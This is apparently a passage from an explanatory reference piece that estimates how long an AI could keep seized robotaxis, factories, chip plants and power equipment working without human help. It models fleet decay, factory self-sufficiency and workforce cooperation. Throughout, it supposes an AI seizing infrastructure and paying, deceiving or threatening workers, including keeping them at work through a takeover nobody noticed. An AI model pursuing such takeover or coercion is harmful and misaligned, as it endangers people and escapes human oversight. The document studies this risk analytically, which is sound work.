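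Other highly automated plants keep some people on every shift. At a Philips factory in the Dutch town of Drachten, 128 robot arms made electric shavers alongside several dozen workers per shift, The New York Times reported in 2012. That was about a tenth as many workers as at a Philips plant in China. An AI that seized the Dutch plant would need far fewer workers than one that seized the Chinese plant, but it would still need some every day.

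The pandemic gives little evidence of how long ordinary plants can run with almost nobody inside, because companies mostly went to great lengths to keep workers there. When Shanghai locked down in spring 2022, Tesla stopped its car factory for about three weeks, then restarted it with around 8,000 employees living on site. New York's grid operator housed more than 30 control-room staff at its two control centres in 2020. Amazon, which already had more warehouse robots than any other company, hired 175,000 extra workers in spring 2020. Its orders had risen sharply, so the hiring doesn't show how many people it needed for its usual work, but its robots could not handle the increase alone.

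### Warehouse robots, drones and humanoids

Warehouse robots can recharge without human help. Amazon's earlier models drove to a charger for about five minutes every hour. But workers still fix robots and pick up goods that fall off shelves and block part of the floor, wearing a vest from Amazon that warns nearby robots to keep clear. Without them, the central coordinator could send robots around one blocked square, but the obstacles would build up, and trucks would still need loading.

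A warehouse can be designed to run with very few people. In 2018 the Chinese retailer JD.com had a warehouse in Shanghai that handled about 200,000 orders a day with four employees, all of whom looked after the robots. An AI could easily hire or threaten four people, but if they left, nobody else would know the equipment.

Delivery drones vary more. Staff fit a fresh battery to Zipline's longer-range aircraft before each launch, while its home-delivery model can dock and charge itself. At a busy pace of ten charges a day, a battery that lasts 400 charges would wear out in 40 days. DJI recommends a basic service for one of its larger commercial drones every 200 flying hours, which ten half-hour flights a day would also reach in 40 days. A hijacker could postpone the service and accept more crashes, but it would still need new batteries.

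Humanoids have the shortest working day, and there is the least evidence about how long they last. Many run for only a few hours on a charge, although the Chinese company UBTech has shown one that changes its own battery. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days, but he offers this as an illustration, without measurements. Figure, a US robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant over about 11 months, and that the forearm failed most often. That is much better than Lee's prototype, but 1,250 hours is only about 52 days of continuous work, and Figure's engineers were there to repair the robots.

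### A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis without help

Suppose an AI seizes Waymo's fleet as it was in February 2026, with 3,000 cars each driving 190 miles a day. The AI answers the cars' requests for advice itself. At the takeover, the cars' battery levels are spread evenly from empty to full, and nobody plugs in another car.

After 12 hours the average car has driven 95 miles. The cars that started with less than 95 miles of charge, about 41% of the fleet, have stopped. The last car stops after 29 hours.

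Now suppose that workers or robots do the charging. Cars would still get stuck after a collision, a puncture or a confusing junction. If a fixed share p of the working cars gets stuck every day and nobody frees them, the share still working after t days is

(1 − p)^t

If 1% of the remaining robotaxis break down each day, half the fleet is out of service after 69 days. The 1% is an assumption, because no robotaxi company publishes the rate at which its cars normally break down. At 5% a day the fleet would halve in about two weeks, and at 0.2% it would take almost a year.

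Tyres wear out predictably with mileage, so they need a different calculation. If a set lasts 30,000 miles and the fleet's tyres are evenly spread across all stages of wear, the cars run out of usable tyres at a steady rate over 158 days. The table combines these losses and rounds the number of working cars to the nearest hundred.

| Time since takeover | No help on site | Charging only | Charging and rescue, but no new tyres |
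|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1,700 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 day | 500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 7 days | 0 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 30 days | 0 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| 90 days | 0 | 500 | 1,300 |
| 158 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cars would run out of charge long before their tyres wore out. If people resumed charging them, the fleet would last for months instead of a day, and charging takes far less skill than repairing a motor. Plugging in 3,000 cars once a day, at an assumed two minutes each, takes 100 hours of work, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. Those people would have to be in the right cities and be able to get into the depots.

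An AI could make its cars last longer than calculated by driving them less. At 19 miles a day, a full battery would last about 12 days if the car switched off its computers while parked, and a set of tyres would last more than four years. The AI could also keep some cars working with tyres and sensors from stuck ones, as airlines do with parts from grounded aircraft, but people or capable robots would have to swap the parts.

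The calculation is too optimistic in other ways. It treats each car's problems as separate, yet in San Francisco and Wuhan dozens of cars failed at once for a shared reason. A blackout could stop the chargers, traffic lights and phone networks at the same moment. It also leaves out bad weather, roads blocked by stalled cars and owners trying to take the fleet back.

Robots that repaired other robots would change the result most. A humanoid fleet could keep itself going if spare parts kept arriving and each robot did more hours of work between breakdowns than other robots spent fixing it. If robots broke down every 100 hours and each repair took ten hours of robot labour, repairs would use about a tenth of the fleet's time. Lee accepts that an AI needing only a thousand humanoids could constantly repair or replace them even if they broke down weekly. But today's humanoids can't reliably do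 repairs.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair, spare parts and energy supply. The paper suggests that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. Its difficulty ratings came from chatbots, so the list is more useful than the forecast.

### Working life by machine type

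The ranges below assume that the power stays on and nobody tries to recover the machines. Routine help means charging, loading and clearing jams, but not major repairs or new parts.

| Machine | With nobody on site | With routine help | How firm the range is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi in normal use | 1 to 2 days | 2 to 6 months | Firm for the first figure, which follows from mileage and battery range; rough for the second |
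| Factory arm in an ordinary line | Minutes to a day | Weeks to months before a part of the line fails | Fairly firm that supplies run out first; the exact time varies by plant |
| Factory arm in a lights-out plant | Up to about 30 days | Months to more than a year | Rests largely on one company's plants |
| Warehouse robot | Hours to a few days | Months | Rough, because companies publish few failure rates |
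| Delivery drone | One flight to a few days | 1 to 3 months | Moderate for batteries; rough for everything else |
| Humanoid | 1 to 5 hours, or a few days if it can charge itself | Days to a few months | Weak, because the robots are new and most figures come from their makers |

A robot arm can last much longer than these figures suggest. The IFR has traditionally assumed in its counts that a factory robot works for 12 years, and many work longer. A commandeered arm that stopped on the first day for lack of parts could start again a year later if someone supplied them, whereas a drone's battery would have degraded in storage.

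## Whether seized factories could make robots, chips and power equipment

An AI could keep using commandeered machines for much longer if it could make spare parts and replacements. How far it could do this depends on closure, the share of a production system's parts and inputs that the system can make itself. A car plant has low closure because it buys steel, tyres, chips and thousands of other parts. The world economy has complete closure because it has no outside suppliers.

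### A factory that copies itself

In 1980 a NASA summer study examined whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe one design, which would start as a 100-ton "seed" and grow outwards. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract the useful elements, turn them into components, and build those into machines, including more of the factory.

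*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the study's report, lists three requirements for complete closure. The factory must process and assemble all of its own materials, generate enough power in a usable form, and control every step. A capable AI could provide most of the control itself, so after a seizure it would mainly lack materials, parts and power.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that some systems could make 90 to 96% of what they needed. Engineers sometimes called the rest "vitamin parts". These might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make, so Earth would supply them.

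A system that makes 95% of its own parts still stops when it runs out of the other 5%. Suppose a factory can make every robot part except gearboxes, and each robot needs six. With 600 gearboxes in stock, it can finish 100 robots. It then can't finish any more without new gearboxes, however many other parts it makes.

An AI that planned ahead could stockpile the missing parts, since they are often small. If these parts made up 5% of the weight of a 60-kilogram humanoid, a supply for 10,000 robots would weigh 30 tonnes, or about two truckloads. But a stock that would last ten years at constant output would last less than four if output doubled every year.

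Full closure can also require far more raw material than partial closure. The NASA team compared the elements in lunar soil with those that a factory would need. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product gave more than 90% closure. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for the team's own simplified design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a design with 84 elements, based on what US industry consumed. Earth has much richer ores, so the exact figures don't apply there, but they suggest that an AI could make its task easier by designing simpler machines from fewer materials.

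Each gap in production also creates new ones, because the machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. According to the NASA team, the list of parts never ends if making each one requires, on average, more than one new part. If the average is below one, the list eventually stops growing. With N original kinds of part and an average of r new kinds for each, the total is

N ÷ (1 − r)

A design with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 in total if r were 0.5, but 10,000 if r were 0.9.

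The NASA team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, since human industry already achieves it, but did not know how small a self-sufficient group of machines could be. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle still treated closure as the fundamental problem. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) roughly estimates the mass and time needed to start a self-sustaining industry on the Moon, and predicts that most of the necessary advances will come in robot automation and 3D printing. Nobody has built a fully self-sufficient factory.

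Robots build other robots in Fanuc's lights-out plants. Freitas and Zachary describe the company's 1980 plans for a plant that would produce about $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year with only 100 supervisory staff. Such a plant would need much less labour, but it would not be self-sufficient because its steel, chips and electricity would still come from elsewhere.

### Making a robot

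People build today's humanoids, and the robots contribute almost nothing to making more of themselves. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, worked out when robots could sustain their own growth. In their model, this happens only if

P = (r ÷ δ) × exp(K × a)

is greater than 1. Here r is the number of new robots that each working robot produces in a year, δ is the share of robots that stop working each year, and a is the number of robots in billions. The exponential term allows robots to become more or less productive as their numbers grow, and K sets the strength of that effect.

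If robots lasted two years on average, δ would be 0.5, and each robot would have to produce at least one other in that time. With only tens of thousands of robots, a is so small that the exponential term would make almost no difference unless K were enormous. Zaccone and colleagues have no production data from which to estimate r. If a factory lacked even one essential part, r would be zero.

Binder compares a humanoid's parts to a car's, since both use metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. An AI that seized car plants and their suppliers would therefore have a useful start on building humanoids. But a humanoid has many more precision joints than a car, and each major joint needs a motor, bearings, a reducer, a position sensor and chips to control it.

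The best compact motors use magnets that contain rare-earth metals. China makes roughly nine-tenths of these magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them. The next month, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. Elon Musk said the rules were also affecting Tesla's Optimus robot. Motors without rare-earth magnets are usually heavier or weaker.

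Only a few companies, mostly in Japan and China, make precision reducers in large numbers. More companies in more countries make bearings, so an AI would have more places to look for them. The chips in a robot's joints are mostly simple, older types that many plants can make.

Machines grind the gears and wind most of the motors, while people load materials, replace worn tools and do much of the final assembly. Workers also make wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a machine's electronics, largely by hand because cables bend and tangle. When Russia's invasion closed harness plants in western Ukraine in 2022, Volkswagen and BMW had to stop some production lines in Germany because they couldn't finish cars without this cheap and fairly simple part.

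### Making an advanced chip

Chipmakers start with silicon wafers, most of which come from five companies. Wafer makers melt purified silicon in crucibles made of extremely pure quartz, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into wafers. Most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks.

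Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on each wafer. The smallest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML sold fewer than 50 of them in 2024. They depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and ASML's engineers help maintain them in customers' plants. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded, so ASML might also disable the machines in a chip plant that an AI had seized.

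Chipmaking also needs very pure gases and light-sensitive coatings called photoresists. A few companies, most of them Japanese, make the most advanced photoresists. Many of these chemicals keep for only months, so an AI couldn't rely on a large stockpile.

Inside the plant, overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines through more than a thousand steps, which take about three months. Lee assumes companies have already automated most of the routine work. People remain mainly to repair the machines, including at night.

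An AI could put off this problem if it already had enough chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that a server with eight current AI chips could do the thinking of more than 100 workers. At that rate, a million seized chips could do the thinking of more than 12 million workers. The estimate depends on how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of 10,000. Data centres usually keep their chips for several years, so the AI might have time to solve the problem if it kept control of the data centres.

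Readers of *Part 1* disagreed about how much chips would limit a growing automated economy. One suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chip production is too small a share of the economy's equipment to hold back growth, though he had not studied the question in detail. Another reader said that extreme ultraviolet machines might be hard to multiply quickly, but that output of older types of chip would be much easier to increase.

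Binder's reply is more convincing for a peaceful economy, which could move money and engineers to the chip industry. After a seizure, a part's small share of the cost would matter little, because a missing part can stop a machine completely even if it accounts for only 1% of the price.

### Making a large power transformer

Power stations need large transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and cities need others to lower it again. A large one can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers usually build them to order, so they can't mass-produce a single design.

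A transformer's core consists of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which wastes little energy when its magnetic field changes. Only one company makes this steel in the United States. Workers stack the sheets and wind insulated copper into coils, often guiding the copper by hand. A winder can take years to become fully skilled, and a small fault in the insulation can destroy the finished transformer. Workers then dry the coils for days, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer at high voltage. The transformer also needs a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage, which only a few companies make.

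The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting an average of about 128 weeks for a large transformer, or 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Much of that time is spent in a queue, so an AI that seized a transformer factory could move its own order to the front, but it would still need steel and people to wind the coils.

Redesign could help with some materials, but somebody would still have to wind the transformers. *Part 1* suggests replacing copper windings with aluminium, which would make transformers about 1.3 times larger and heavier. A reader agreed about the size but thought they would typically be lighter.

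An AI might also avoid the largest transformers by generating power next to its data centres. The NASA team planned to run its lunar factory on solar cells the factory made itself, because a nuclear plant would have been too heavy and hard to copy. Solar panels on Earth would need batteries for the night and many smaller electrical parts, but companies make those in much greater numbers than large transformers.

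Electrical transformers often work for 40 years or more. Unless fighting destroyed many of them, an AI would need new ones mainly to expand. It would run short of working robots long before it ran short of transformers, and probably before it ran short of chips.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Machines and drawings may not be enough to run a factory. Cotra and Lee discuss tacit knowledge, the skill and experience that people use without having written it down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as the settings that keep one machine from causing a certain fault.

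Cotra replied that companies would train AI on the most valuable of these skills, and that a capable AI could learn others by trial and error. Lee questioned how profitable automating the plants would be, since replacing the staff might not speed up production much. Collier, the moderator, pointed out that efforts to bring chip production to the United States keep running short of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than Taiwan's TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, is preparing to supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wondered whether the real difficulty was moving expertise from Taiwan to America.

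TSMC's experience supports him on that point. In 2023 it delayed production at its first Arizona plant by about a year because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The plant eventually started production, so the knowledge could be transferred, but at first this depended on bringing in people who already had it.

A US nuclear weapons programme came closer to Lee's thought experiment. By 2000 the government needed more of a classified material known as Fogbank, which it had stopped making years earlier. Most of the experienced staff had gone, and the records were poor. Engineers eventually found that the process depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern methods removed. Recovering the process for this one material took years, though not decades, and an advanced chip plant depends on a great many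 materials.

An AI that seized a chip plant would have some advantages over the people in Lee's example. It could study the company's maintenance records, sensor readings and internal messages as well as textbooks, and compare thousands of past faults at once. But some experiments would take time no matter how intelligent the AI was. If each full test of a new process took three months, ten tests in a row would take two and a half years. The AI could still test many steps faster and run different versions side by side, as engineers already do.

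Cotra's argument about training concerns a world where chipmakers have already automated the difficult jobs. An AI that waited for this could gain the knowledge along with the factories, whereas one that seized a plant today would have to rely mostly on trial and error or persuade the staff to stay.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that growth could still be rapid if machines couldn't do a few tasks. If people must still do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers "freed from every other task" could do the remaining one. He expects engineers would probably have found ways to automate the last tasks by then.

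The arithmetic is simple. Let s be the share of the work that people must do, and w the share of the original workforce that does it. The available workers then allow output of

w ÷ s

times the normal level. In Binder's example, everyone moves to the remaining work, so w is 1, s is 0.05 and output can reach 20 times normal.

The economists Jones and Tonetti are much less optimistic, even about a peaceful economy. In their model, the tasks that people still do are "weak links", because producing more of everything else is a poor substitute for them. Automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. They call the paper very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

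Binder's argument relies on people moving willingly to the jobs that remain. In a peaceful economy, wages would encourage this. After a hostile takeover, workers freed from other tasks might go home, join the resistance or live too far from the new jobs. The table applies the same formula to a seizure, which is this reference's own calculation, not Binder's.

| Share of the workforce that cooperates | People must do 5% of the work | People must do 20% | People must do 50% |
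|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 times normal output | 5 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 times | normal output | 40% of normal |
| 5% | normal output | 25% of normal | 10% of normal |
| 1% | 20% of normal | 5% of normal | 2% of normal |
| 0% | none | none | none |

Existing machines would limit output at first, so the figures above normal output would matter only after the AI had built more factories. The 5% column describes an economy far more automated than today's. Manufacturers now have only one industrial robot for every 66 employees, so an AI that took over today would probably be closer to the 50% column, where even a fifth of the workforce could support less than half of normal output.

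An AI would be in a much better position in a highly automated economy. A plant that once employed 2,000 people could run normally with 100, and an AI might be able to pay, deceive or threaten that many. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the physical work and nobody is sure how hard the last few people would be to replace.

The formula also treats workers as interchangeable, which makes the AI's task look easier than it would be. A transformer winder can't step in for a chip engineer, and a surplus of workers at one factory doesn't help another a thousand miles away. If a product depended on ten suppliers, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping enough staff, all ten would succeed only 35% of the time. With 50 suppliers, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers would improve these odds, as would anything that kept workers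 on the job at every supplier, such as a takeover that nobody had noticed.

### A whole country or scattered plants

An AI that controlled a national government could avoid many of these problems. The factories would keep their staff, managers, suppliers and payroll, and most people might go on working because they needed the money or didn't know who was giving the orders. The AI would also have police to deal with those who refused.

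Foreign rulers have sometimes made large gains this way. During the Second World War, Germany took payments from occupied France worth more than a third of French output in 1941, with help from a French government that kept the administration running. But when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in 1923 to collect overdue coal, workers and officials refused to cooperate, with the German government's support. France controlled the mines but at first received far less coal than Germany had been delivering before the occupation.

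No single country has all the factories an AI would need to make robots, chips and power equipment at today's level of technology without imports. China comes closest for robots and electrical equipment and makes most of the magnets, but it cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines. The United States has advanced chip plants but imports most of its large transformers.

Russia's car industry shows how losing foreign parts can disrupt manufacturing in a large industrial country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions and the departure of foreign companies cut Russian car production by about two-thirds in a year. The country's largest carmaker resumed production with simplified models that had no airbags or anti-lock brakes. Output later recovered with help from Chinese companies. An AI could also simplify the products it made, but it might not have help from a friendly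 industrial country.

Seizing scattered plants would leave the AI with even less. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the chips, and within weeks Honda had to cut car production in North America. The Dutch government had legal authority and faced no violence, but controlling the company in one country did not give it control of the rest of the supply chain.

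A violent takeover could break trade much more widely. Ships might stay in port, insurers might refuse to cover them, and banks might stop processing payments. A mine in Chile would have no reason to send copper to a buyer that might not pay, even if nobody nearby had seen a hostile robot. The AI could end up with intact factories but no materials to run them.

The automated sector in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* also depends on trade at first, because it builds its first factories with goods and services from the rest of the economy. An AI that fought its suppliers would lose those supplies when it had the fewest machines of its own.

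An AI that had already broken trade might still survive on a small scale. Solar panels can last for decades, and a few capable robots could in theory collect chips, batteries and spare parts from abandoned buildings, then slowly rebuild simpler versions of the lost industries. The robots would need to repair one another, which today's robots can't reliably do. The AI would also need many years without interference, which would be unlikely while people were looking for it.
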